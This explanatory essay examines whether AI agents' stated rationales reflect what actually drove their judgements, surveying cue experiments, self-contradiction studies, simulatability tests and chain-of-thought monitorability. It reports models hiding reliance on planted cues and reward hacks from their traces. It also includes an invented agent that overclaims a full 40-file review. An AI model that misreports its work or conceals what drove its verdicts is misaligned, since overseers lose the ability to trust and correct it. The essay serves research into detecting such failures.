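# The gap between an AI agent's stated rationale and the process behind its judgement

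## What separates a stated rationale from the process behind a judgement

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools that let it open files, run commands and respond to the results. Engineers use agents for tasks such as reviewing code, diagnosing outages and auditing systems. Each of these tasks ends in a judgement, such as "this function is vulnerable" or "safe to release". The agent usually gives a stated rationale with the judgement, meaning any text about why it reached that judgement or what it did on the way. People read the rationale to decide how far to trust the judgement. This only works if the rationale describes what produced the judgement, and researchers have found many cases in which it does not. A rationale that does has fidelity, which most papers call faithfulness.

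### How a model writes and how an agent works

A language model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple computing units joined by connections. Training sets the strengths of these connections, which are called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, developers expose the network to billions or trillions of examples of text and other material. In post-training, they refine it, partly by rewarding some outputs and penalising others. Whether the model learns to give true rationales therefore depends a good deal on whether developers reward true rationales or convincing ones.

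The trained model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. From the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the network again. This choice usually involves chance, so the same question can get different answers. During each run, called a forward pass, the network computes activations, which are long lists of numbers that the user never sees. When a user asks the model why it gave an answer, the model produces its reply by the same procedure, and no step checks that reply against the activations behind the earlier answer.

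Many current models write a long reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, before they answer. The safety report illustrates this with a riddle about something that is "dark as night in the morning light", lives up high until someone grinds it and sits dry until someone drowns it. A model without a trace answers "a sugar cube", while a model with one checks a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues and settles on the coffee bean.

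Traces help because they let a model carry out more steps in sequence. A network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps a single pass can perform. In *Opening the Black Box*, a survey of how models do multi-step reasoning, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) explain that every extra token adds another pass, and that later passes can use the written steps as an external memory. The words themselves may matter less than they seem to, since models in some of the reviewed experiments solved hard problems after writing nothing but filler dots. Other experiments found a direct route from question to answer running alongside the written steps. One line of text can therefore capture at most part of such a computation.

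*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent works. The program around the model, known as the harness or scaffolding, sends it instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. The model then outputs either a tool call, such as a command to list a directory, or a message to the user. The harness executes a tool call, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again, possibly hundreds of times for one request. The loop stops when the model outputs a message instead of a tool call, such as "I added the architecture.md you asked for".

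The harness can keep a complete transcript of every message, tool call and result, but the model works within a context window, a maximum number of tokens per query. When a conversation exceeds a set threshold, Codex replaces the history with a shorter list of items. On a long job, the model may therefore write its closing report with only a condensed version of its earlier work in the prompt. The user may also see less than the full trace, because Codex receives the model's reasoning as a short readable summary and an encrypted block.

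### Three kinds of stated rationale

A reasoning trace comes before the answer, so it can be one of the answer's causes. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tested this directly on a small open model, Qwen3-8B. The model had to act on files after an announcement had changed which of them was locked. Without a trace, it moved the currently locked file in 17 test pairs and the unlocked one in 4. With its own trace, it moved the locked file in 4 pairs and the unlocked one in 37. When the experimenters substituted a trace written for the opposite version of the task, the model mostly followed it even though it was wrong for the situation, moving the locked file in 39 pairs and the unlocked one in 4.

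A trace is not always part of the computation that produces the answer. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) points out that later passes can use the written tokens or ignore them. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) found that, across nine open-weight models, the answer had often settled inside the network before the trace reached it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes the difference in terms of the prompt (P), the chain of thought (C) and the answer (A). In faithful reasoning, information flows P → C → A. Unfaithful reasoning also has a shortcut, P → A, and the trace may look sensible, and even agree with the answer, without being the computation that produced it.

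A self-explanation is the set of reasons a model gives the reader for its own answer, either before or after giving that answer. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) randomly varied the order when they collected explanations from 18 models for *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) also collected explanations in which the model had to justify an answer it had already given, without changing it. Such an explanation cannot have caused the answer, but it may still describe the causes accurately. Usage varies on whether reasoning traces count as self-explanations. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) counts the chain of thought as one form of self-explanation. The distinction is useful for agents because the trace may help produce the answer and is often hidden, while the self-explanation is addressed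 to the reader.

A work report is an agent's closing account of what it read, ran, changed and found. It is the easiest of the three to check because much of it concerns actions, which leave records. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, define an overclaim as a report of work that the agent's own transcript shows it did not do, such as reading a file it never opened. This definition does not depend on the agent's intent or the quality of the delivered work. They distinguish overclaims from unfaithful explanations, which leave out what drove an answer. A closing message can easily contain both, because agents tend to give their reasons and list their actions together.

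### Fidelity, plausibility and correctness

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the standard definitions of plausibility and faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds that a faithful explanation names every factor that made a real difference to the decision and correctly describes how those factors worked together to produce it. It need not mention every internal computation, so a faithful account of a code review can leave out the model's activations as long as it names the features of the code that made the difference.

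Correctness is a third property. It depends on facts about the world, in this case whether the function is really vulnerable and whether what the rationale says about the code is true. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, note that earlier checks for false statements in model output dealt with knowledge of the world, so they could not show whether an explanation reflected the model's own reasoning.

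A rationale can be wrong and still be faithful to the process behind the judgement. Suppose an agent misreads a safe library call as unsafe, flags a database query as open to attack, and gives the supposedly unsafe call as its reason. The finding is false, but the rationale accurately describes how the agent reached it. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about incorrect predictions in general. Such a rationale is useful to anyone debugging the agent.

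The reverse case, an explanation that is correct but unfaithful, is harder to spot. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The researchers found features that worked like a lookup table ("add something near 36 to something near 60") alongside features for calculation. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding digit by digit and carrying the one. That method is valid, but the description leaves out the lookup features. In a related pattern seen in reasoning traces, a model computes a triangle's longest side as 16, then uses the correct value, 13, a few lines later without mentioning the change. Anyone who followed the written steps would not reach the model's result.

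Explanations that are plausible but unfaithful worry people most. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was better qualified for a nursing job, a man of 54 or a woman of 26. Over 100 trials, the model chose the woman 74% of the time, citing age, skills and character. The researchers then swapped the candidates' sexes and changed nothing else. The model again chose the woman, now the 54-year-old, 70% of the time. Its explanations never mentioned sex, and each looks like an ordinary hiring note when read alone.

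The same distinction applies to citations. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) examines systems that look up documents and cite them. It treats a causal link between the cited text and the answer as a basic condition of a faithful citation, so a citation fails this condition if the document supports the answer but did not influence it.

Readers cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful just by reading it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human ratings of an explanation measure plausibility, since anyone who already understood the model's process would not need the explanation. Better decisions by the people who use an explanation are also weak evidence that it is faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would learn to trust the explanations that looked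 better and would perform better, even though the highlighting was unrelated to how the system reached its answers. They also argue that fidelity should be treated as a matter of degree. Every explanation simplifies, so a determined critic can always find an input on which it fails, and it is more useful to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given task and kind of input.

### The gap in formal terms

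Let D be the set of factors on which the judgement causally depends, and F the set of factors that the rationale names. A factor belongs to D if changing it, with everything else held fixed, changes the judgement or its probability. The gap then has three parts:

- omitted causes, which are in D and not in F;
- invented causes, which are in F and not in D;
- causes in both sets to which the rationale gives the wrong weight or the wrong direction, for instance by listing as a point against release something that in fact counted in its favour.

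Since models answer with probabilities, membership of D comes in degrees. Matton and colleagues supply a measure. For a question x and a factor C, they change C to each of its alternative values c′ and see how far the distribution of answers Y moves:

CE(x, C) = average over c′ of KL( P(Y | x with C changed to c′) ‖ P(Y | x) )

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution departs from another. It is zero when they are identical. Fidelity is the correlation, across all the factors in the question, between each factor's causal effect and the estimated probability that the model's explanations present it as an influence. It approaches 1 when explanations mostly name the strong factors and leave out the weak ones.

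The definition of D has a known weakness. If two factors are each sufficient for the verdict, changing either one alone makes no difference, so both appear to have no effect. This is a practical problem for measuring D because networks can run several routes to an answer in parallel.

Agents add two more kinds of mismatch. An agent may misreport its actions, so that its account differs from the transcript, or it may draw a conclusion that does not follow from its stated premises. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) isolates the second kind in simulated poker, where every decision can be compared with a reference action. It separates two steps, from reasoning to stated decision and from stated decision to action. In about a third of the interpretable errors by the model Haiku, the agent estimated its inputs correctly, restated its own rule and then drew a conclusion that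 contradicted the rule, almost always (99.5%) in the cautious direction. Such a rationale might name all the right factors even though the decision does not follow from them.

### An invented example: the payments review

The following case is invented, including its numbers. A company asks an agent to review the 40 files of a payments service and say whether the service is safe to release. The agent opens 25 files. One of them contains a programmer's comment, "approved by security". The agent's verdict is "safe to release", and its report describes a full review of all 40 files, which found sound input validation throughout. (Input validation is code that rejects malformed or malicious data.)

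Suppose engineers now run the agent many times on altered copies of the service, and that it opens the same 25 files each time.

| Change to the service | Runs ending in "safe to release" | Causal effect (KL, natural logarithm) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | – |
| Delete the "approved by security" comment | 30% | 1.03 |
| Remove validation from the 25 opened files | 85% | 0.01 |
| Remove validation from the 15 unopened files | 90% | 0 |

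The comment is an omitted cause. It has the largest effect on the verdict of anything in the table, but the report never mentions it. Validation in the 15 unopened files is an invented cause. The report gives it as a ground for the verdict, but the contents of those files never entered the model's context and so could not have affected the verdict. Validation in the 25 opened files is a real cause whose weight the report greatly overstates. The report bases the whole verdict on it, but its effect is about one eightieth of the comment's. If every report named validation in both groups of files and none named the comment, the correlation that Matton and colleagues use would be almost −1, the lowest possible score.

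The phrase "all 40 files" misreports an action, and a reader would see this by checking the transcript, without any experiment. In the remaining kind of mismatch, the conclusion contradicts the stated premises. Suppose an agent writes the rule "release only if every endpoint validates its input" in its trace, notes that the refund endpoint does not, and then concludes that the service is safe. That conclusion contradicts the premises, whatever caused it.

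The service might still be safe, in which case the verdict is correct but all of these mismatches remain. The task is close to real tests. For example, one of Smyth and colleagues' scenarios is a go/no-go release check on a payments service.

### What people want fidelity for

One use of a stated rationale is to predict the next judgement. Mayne and colleagues base their definition of a faithful explanation on this use, so reading one should make someone better at guessing the model's answers to similar questions. They describe a dilemma in which a car will kill four men if it stays on course and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to stay on course, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. A reader who relied on the principle would have predicted that it would stay on course again. In the payments case,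 a manager who believes the report will expect the agent to reject the next service that lacks validation, and will be wrong most of the time if someone has left a reassuring comment in the code.

Engineers also use stated rationales to find errors. Barez and colleagues imagine a self-driving car whose vision system detects a cyclist but classifies it as a static sign, while the trace reads "no obstacles ahead". Engineers would look for a detection failure when the fault was in classification. The payments team would likewise spend its time on how the agent handles validation and leave unfixed the influence of comments on its judgement, which an attacker could exploit by typing three words.

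Whether an explanation is faithful also affects who is held accountable for a decision. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that the judge believes reflects the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because it has legal consequences. Herrewijnen and colleagues see a role for self-explanations in auditing automated decisions and in helping the people affected contest them, but caution that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon". After a breach at the payments company, an investigator would want to know that nobody had reviewed 15 of the files, and whose comment had been used in place of a security check.

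Researchers draw four lessons from the gap. Some treat a rationale as only a plausible story until separate evidence supports it, a position Barez and colleagues defend for reasoning traces. Others think rationales carry real information about how a model will behave, despite their lapses, and Mayne and colleagues supply much of the evidence for this. A third group thinks people should check the work itself, through transcripts, tests and the code, and give little weight to the agent's account of it. A fourth looks for the process in the model's activations, where it takes place.

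## The case that rationales are plausible stories

The view that rationales are plausible stories has a precedent in research on people. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a supposed consumer survey in which 52 passers-by examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. People favoured the right-most pair over the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when explaining the choice, and virtually everyone denied its influence when asked. Natural reasons for liking stockings, such as the knit, weave or sheerness, could not explain the preference because the pairs did not differ in these ways.

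Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain a choice by judging which causes would be plausible, rather than by remembering how they made it. In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and later named, among other things, a detergent. Memorising the pairs doubled the average frequency of target words such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could recall the pairs, but almost none gave them as a reason. Instead they offered explanations such as "My mother uses Tide". Other people, given only a description of the experiment, guessed which pairs would have an effect, and their guesses correlated with the students' own reports. Neither group was right about the true effects. Because outsiders gave similar answers, the students could have produced theirs without any inside knowledge.

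Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge several limits. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. The researchers also questioned people after the choice, so the studies cannot show that people never notice a process while it is happening. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) adds the philosophical objection that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision process with the process itself, and that only the process is a proper target of introspection. This objection may hold for human introspection, but it does not help someone who reads an agent's rationale to learn what caused the verdict.

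The experimental design works well for language models, because researchers can put the same question to the same model with and without a given detail, whereas Nisbett and Wilson could only compare groups of people. Their explanation may also apply to models, since a model trained on human writing has plenty of material on what usually counts as a good reason. The shoppers were explaining a choice they had already made, as a model does when it explains itself after answering, but a reasoning trace comes before the answer and can shape it. Experiments on people also cannot show whether a neural network has any access to its own processing.

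### Planted cues

Turpin and colleagues applied this design to GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one test, they wrote the worked examples in a prompt so that the correct option was always in the same position. According to Barez and colleagues, the models then often picked the option in that position, accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks, and the explanations never mentioned the ordering.

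Agarwal and colleagues illustrate the method with the sentence "David Silva took a throw in", which a model had to label plausible or implausible. When option B was "plausible", the model chose B and explained that throw-ins are common in football. After the options swapped places, it chose B again, which now meant "implausible", and explained that goalkeepers or defenders usually take throws.

These early results came from models that wrote out their steps because a prompt asked them to. Developers have since trained models to reason at length before answering. In April 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops Claude, tested two of these reasoning models for *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that they inserted six kinds of cue into multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases in which a cue had influenced the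 answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cue in its trace 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time.

The unfaithful traces were longer than the faithful ones, so brevity is unlikely to explain the omissions. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which the prompt for a trigonometry problem included the hint "the answer is 4". The model wrote a derivation in several steps, some with invented arithmetic, and arrived at 4.

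Chen and colleagues also studied reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its designers didn't intend. When reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well, made the models use cues more often, they mentioned using them less than 2% of the time, so a monitor reading only the traces would have missed nearly all of this use.

Newer models have since replaced both, and Young tested whether the low rates held more widely, using 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose weights anyone can download, and 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered each question once without a cue and once with each of six cues, all pointing to the same wrong answer. Young counted a cue as influential if the model changed its answer to that wrong one. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the trace acknowledged relying on the cue.

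Five of the cues consisted of added text. They changed the answer in 10,276 runs, about a third of the runs that contained them, and the models acknowledged the cue in 69.7% of those. The rate ran from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and the size of a model did little to predict it. The kind of cue mattered a great deal:

| What the added text claimed | Answers it changed | Share acknowledged in the trace |
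|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| This answer comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The overall average makes the models look better than it should, because the grader and stolen-key cues, which models acknowledge most, make up 59% of the cases. If each kind of cue had equal weight, the figure would be about 63%. The cues that models acknowledge least are also the closest to ordinary work. Engineers often tell an agent what a senior colleague thinks, or ask it to look again at something it has already judged. The comment "approved by security" in the payments example is one such cue.

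People who see only the final answer learn even less. In a cruder keyword count, Young found mentions of the cue in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the cue in 93% of its traces and none of its final answers. Short answers may explain part of this gap, since the prompt told the models to select one option, which doesn't require an explanation.

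Scores for the same model also vary widely between studies. DeepSeek R1 acknowledged 39% of influential cues in Anthropic's test and 74.8% in Young's. Barez and colleagues cite a third figure, 59%, from Chua and Evans, who found only 7% for DeepSeek-V3, a model without the same training in reasoning. Young suggests that the 74.8% is higher than Anthropic's figure because of more explicit cues, possible updates to the model and a more generous standard for acknowledgement. So none of these percentages is a fixed property of a model. Researchers also dispute whether cue tests measure fidelity at all.

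The evidence on more recent commercial models is thinner. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) reports tests of 11 models in December 2025. With an ordinary step-by-step prompt, the models mentioned planted cues in 20.7% of 1,908 trials. The rate was 2% for GPT-5.2 and 48.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These figures look worse than Young's, but they include trials in which the cue had no effect on the answer, so a rationale could leave it out and still be complete.

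### Contradictions without planted cues

In all of these experiments, the researchers supplied the misleading influence themselves. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting any such influence. They asked 15 models pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", asking each question separately, ten times. The correct answers are Yes to one and No to the other, so a model that consistently argues for No on both contradicts itself.

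Gemini 2.5 Flash often contradicted itself when asked about the relative positions of a river in India and a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river lies south of the salt flat, it compared hemispheres and correctly answered No in 99% of trials. Asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, it wrongly answered No in 63% of trials, often arguing that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Each argument sounds reasonable on its own, but the second rejects the kind of comparison that the first relies on.

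Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points, the model leaned towards Yes or No across that whole type of question, and its errors followed that lean. By this strict standard, GPT-4o-mini was unfaithful on 13.49% of the 4,834 pairs, Claude 3.5 Haiku on 7.42%, DeepSeek R1 on 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking enabled on 0.04%, or two pairs. When the researchers raised Sonnet's thinking limit from 1,024 to 64,000 tokens, its rate rose to 0.25%, and it made up reasons for answering some questions it had previously declined to answer.

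One less damning explanation, that rewording a question changes which facts a model recalls, cannot account for all the unfaithful pairs. Models did often change their facts between versions, for instance by giving the same film two different release dates, but in a median of 18% of the unfaithful pairs they kept the facts and switched the argument. Arcuschin and colleagues also examined the activations of Llama 3.3 70B while it was processing the prompt. From these they could predict about two thirds of the variation in how strongly the model leaned towards Yes or No on different types of question. The lean therefore seems to have been partly in place before the model wrote any reasoning.

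The lowest rates are too small to mean much. Even after careful filtering, Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that about 2% of their pairs remain ambiguous, which is more than the share that either R1 or Sonnet with thinking failed on. One failure they describe for Sonnet depends on the area of the city of Mérida, which is about 27 square kilometres according to the Spanish Wikipedia and 59 according to the English one.

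The same paper also reports unfaithful reasoning in mathematics. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its thinking mode off, was asked to find every n for which positive whole numbers satisfy 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ. It found a solution for n = 1, tried a single set of numbers for n = 2, then claimed that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every n above 1. The answer was right, but the trace contains no such examination. In a fresh conversation, the same model judged the step invalid. An agent does much the same when it opens one file and reports a careful review of the whole service.

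### From omitted causes to the general claim

Barez and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces are "neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability", meaning a trustworthy understanding of how a model reaches its outputs. The argument from the evidence to this claim has four steps:

1. An explanation of a judgement has to identify what made the difference to it. If swapping a stated reason for its opposite leaves the answer unchanged, the reason was irrelevant.
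2. When researchers know one of the real causes, they find that models often leave it out and give other reasons.
3. Rationales with such omissions can read just as well as those without them.
4. A rationale alone therefore cannot show whether the causes it names are the ones that mattered, and nobody should treat it as an explanation until other evidence supports it.

An imagined case from Agarwal and colleagues shows why the third step matters. A model predicts a patient's risk of epilepsy and cites the white blood cell count and serotonin level, but it actually relies on the day of the week of the appointment. The doctor sees sensible medical reasons and has no cause to look further. Agarwal and colleagues consider self-explanations "plausible by default" because models learn from human writing and then from human ratings, though how much training contributes is a separate question. Many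 researchers take traces at face value. Barez and colleagues estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought treated them as a way to interpret the model, including 17 of 27 papers on autonomous systems.

A rationale can be useful even if it fails as an explanation. Barez and colleagues consider a model that copies a diagnosis from similar cases in its training data and then defends it with textbook medicine. A doctor can check the textbook reasoning however the model reached the diagnosis. But the rationale then only justifies the conclusion, and a sound justification can still hide a bias that will produce a wrong diagnosis for the next patient.

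The argument is weakest when it generalizes from planted cues to ordinary work. Cue studies estimate how often a model fails to mention a strong, misleading influence when one is present, but not how often ordinary tasks contain one. Nisbett and Wilson's results have a similar limitation. Failure rates are far lower without planted cues. Arcuschin and colleagues found rates below half a percent for seven of the 15 models they tested.

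However, the two kinds of rate have different denominators. Cue studies such as Young's count only answers that a cue changed, while Arcuschin and colleagues count every pair, including those where nothing distorted the answer. Their method also detects only one bias, a lean towards Yes or No, and only on factual questions. They point out that several arguments may be valid on a matter of judgement, so a biased choice among them need not produce a visible contradiction. A verdict of "safe to release" is usually a matter of judgement. The hiring test by Matton and colleagues is closer to this kind of decision because a candidate's sex is a normal part of the input. GPT-3.5's explanations in that test did not mention the candidate's sex.

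Barez and colleagues argue that a network computes along parallel routes that a line of text cannot all follow, so omissions should be common with or without a planted cue. In their example, a model explains why the square root of 144 is 12, and it still answers 12 when the step "144 = 12 × 12" is deleted from its explanation. But they accept that findings from small models may not hold for larger ones, and that an incomplete trace can still give enough insight for a particular task. Leaving out a second route to the same answer is also much less serious than leaving out the comment that changed a security verdict.

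The evidence gives stronger grounds for distrusting any single rationale than for claiming that most rationales are false. Arcuschin and colleagues say that most of the responses they studied were faithful. They recommend using traces to spot and discount bad reasoning, but warn against using them to certify good reasoning. They also warn that low rates of unfaithful reasoning can mislead when a system generates thousands of candidate solutions and keeps the best-looking one, because it may select polished but incorrect reasoning.

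## The case that rationales carry real information

A rationale can leave out an important cause and still tell a reader a good deal about how a model makes its judgements. Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that tests with planted cues treat incomplete rationales as unfaithful, when a short text has to compress a computation spread across a whole network. People who defend rationales on these grounds claim that reading one helps people predict a model's other answers, and that a model cannot do some hard tasks without writing part of the work down.

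### Predicting the next answer

The main evidence on prediction comes from Mayne and colleagues, who tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on questions with two possible answers. Six of their seven datasets contain records, mostly of people, such as patients who may have heart disease or employees who may be about to leave. The seventh consists of dilemmas about whom a car should spare. They took 1,000 pairs of similar cases from each dataset. In the six sets of records, both cases in a pair were real entries and differed in at most two features.

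The model under test answers a question about the first case and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, sees that answer and guesses what the first model will say about the second case. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. The first model then answers the question about the second case, which shows whether each guess was right. Five different predictors did this, and the researchers averaged their results into a score called normalized simulatability gain:

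NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The denominator is the room for improvement. Suppose a manager has to predict the payments agent's verdicts on 100 altered copies of the service, and gets 70 right without the agent's report and 79 right after reading it. The score is (0.79 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.30, so the report removed 30% of the manager's errors. If the manager got only 64 right after reading it, the score would be −0.20, meaning the report made the manager's predictions worse.

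All 18 models scored above zero, from 11.0% for the tiny Qwen 3 0.6B to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B, also a small model. Among the weakest models, larger ones tended to score higher, but the commercial models showed no clear trend with size.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | Highly misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
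| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |

An explanation counts as highly misleading if all five predictors guess wrong after reading it. About 5% to 15% of explanations met this definition, depending on the model. Some of these may only have failed to help, because the definition doesn't require the predictors to have been right beforehand. GPT-5.2 gave a clearly misleading explanation of its answer to the dilemma of the four men and four women, where swapping the sexes reversed its choice, and Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similarly misleading one.

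Average scores differed widely between subjects. Explanations were most useful for diabetes cases, averaging 42.8%, and least useful for the moral dilemmas, averaging 6.0%. Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4% on the dilemmas, so people would have predicted its choices better by ignoring its reasons. A model may have less incentive to present itself well when judging medical and employment records than when answering questions about whose life counts for more.

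Even with the best-scoring explanations, about two thirds of the errors remain. Randomness in the models' answers explains only part of this. A predictor that always knew Gemma 3 27B's most likely answer would have scored 91.0%, while the model's own explanations scored 34.9%. For the Qwen models, explanations were more useful than reasoning traces for predicting answers, perhaps because the explanations were less than a fifth as long and had to name the important features. In Young's cue tests, however, the trace mentioned planted cues far more often than the final answer did. The better text to read may therefore depend on whether the reader wants to predict ordinary verdicts or catch an unusual influence.

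Stronger predictors gained less from the explanations. Qwen3-32B's accuracy rose from 65.0% to 76.9%, while Gemini 3 Flash's rose from 79.4% to 84.2%. Part of the improvement came from reducing the predictors' tendency to predict a changed answer too often. When the answer stayed the same, Qwen3-32B wrongly predicted a change 38.8% of the time without an explanation and 20.4% with one. Any sensible explanation might reduce this error, regardless of its source, so better prediction alone doesn't show that a model's explanations draw on special knowledge of itself.

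### Whether a model has access to its own process

Advait Sarkar has made the sceptical argument that a model generates a self-explanation by the same prediction process as any other text, without access to that process. If so, a model explaining its verdict is in the same position as an outsider who has read the conversation.

A model explaining its own verdict can draw on more than the text of the transcript. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, networks in which each layer can use activations from earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention. When an agent writes "I flagged this function because", its layers can use some of what they computed while processing the function and producing the verdict. An outside model that reads the same transcript has no access to those computations.

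This access has limits. Information moves up through the layers, so the lower layers cannot read what the upper layers computed for an earlier token unless the model wrote it down. During a long job, an agent can also lose access to the activations behind old messages if the harness replaces those messages with a summary. And a model that can read its earlier activations may still not have learned to describe them, as Claude's schoolbook account of how it added 36 and 59 suggests.

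To see whether models use this access, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. If any plausible explanation would do, the substitutes should have worked equally well. They worked slightly less well in all five families, even when the outside model was stronger. The difference was largest for the GPT-5 models, which scored 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with substitutes, and smallest for the Gemma 3 models, which scored 35.0% and 33.2%. The Gemma models write no reasoning trace, so the advantage of their own explanations cannot come from rereading one.

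In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2 stressed how briefly the person had worked there, while Sonnet cited low pay, a junior post, age and education. The researchers then asked about an employee with longer service and more education. All five predictors guessed GPT-5.2's new answer correctly when given GPT-5.2's explanation and wrongly when given Sonnet's.

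The advantage is real but small, since by these figures an outsider's explanation supplied roughly 88% to 95% of the benefit of the model's own. This recalls Nisbett and Wilson's finding that outsiders gave much the same reasons as the people who had made the choice, although here the reasons did help with prediction. The remaining advantage need not come from introspection. The same weights may lead GPT-5.2 both to mention length of service in an explanation and to rely on it in the next case, without the model inspecting its earlier computation. Whether the model introspects matters to an investigator who wants to know what produced a particular verdict, but not to a manager who only wants to predict the next one.

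These questions also differ greatly from an agent's technical work. A similar patient is easy to find because patient records have a fixed list of features, but a code review has no such list, and its verdict may depend on thousands of lines. Mayne and colleagues consider extending their measure to free-form text an open problem, and they warn that an average score does not guarantee anything about the worst cases.

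### Work that a model has to write down

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a position paper by about 40 researchers from the main AI companies and several safety organisations, sets out the argument from necessity for transformers. Within one pass, information can only move up through the layers. Attention carries it from earlier tokens to later ones, but never back down to a lower layer. A result from the top of the network can reach the bottom only if the model writes a token, which the next pass reads as input. Any sufficiently long chain of steps, each depending on the one before, must therefore go through the written text. This argument does not depend on the model having any self-knowledge.

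A hypothetical network with 60 layers, each able to do one step of a calculation, can do at most 60 sequential steps in one pass. A task that needs 1,000 sequential steps therefore takes at least 17 passes, so the model has to write at least 16 intermediate tokens. Filler dots can't replace these tokens. They let the network do more work in parallel, but a token that is always a dot carries no result back to the first layer.

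Those written steps could in principle be in a private code, but Korbak and colleagues expect them to be readable by default because models learn from human text and tend to keep using words in their ordinary senses. They caution that although some of the reasoning has to appear in the trace, other relevant reasoning may not. When a task does not need a trace, a model may still tend to think out loud, but training could remove that tendency.

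The distinction between necessity and propensity helps to explain the poor results with planted cues. A model can use a hint such as "the answer is 4" without any working, so the hint need not appear in the trace. METR, an organisation that evaluates the risks of advanced models, examined clues of varying difficulty. It reported in *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that when a model needed a trace to use a clue, the trace almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to detect it. In the payments example, the comment "approved by security" is an easy clue that can influence a verdict without being mentioned in the trace. Following a customer's input through six files to an unsafe database query is more likely to need written steps, so an engineer would have better reason to trust a trace that sets them out.

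How much reasoning a model can do without writing it down depends on its design. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through an interpretable step, such as a written token. The paper gives upper limits on this depth for Google's Gemma 3 models.

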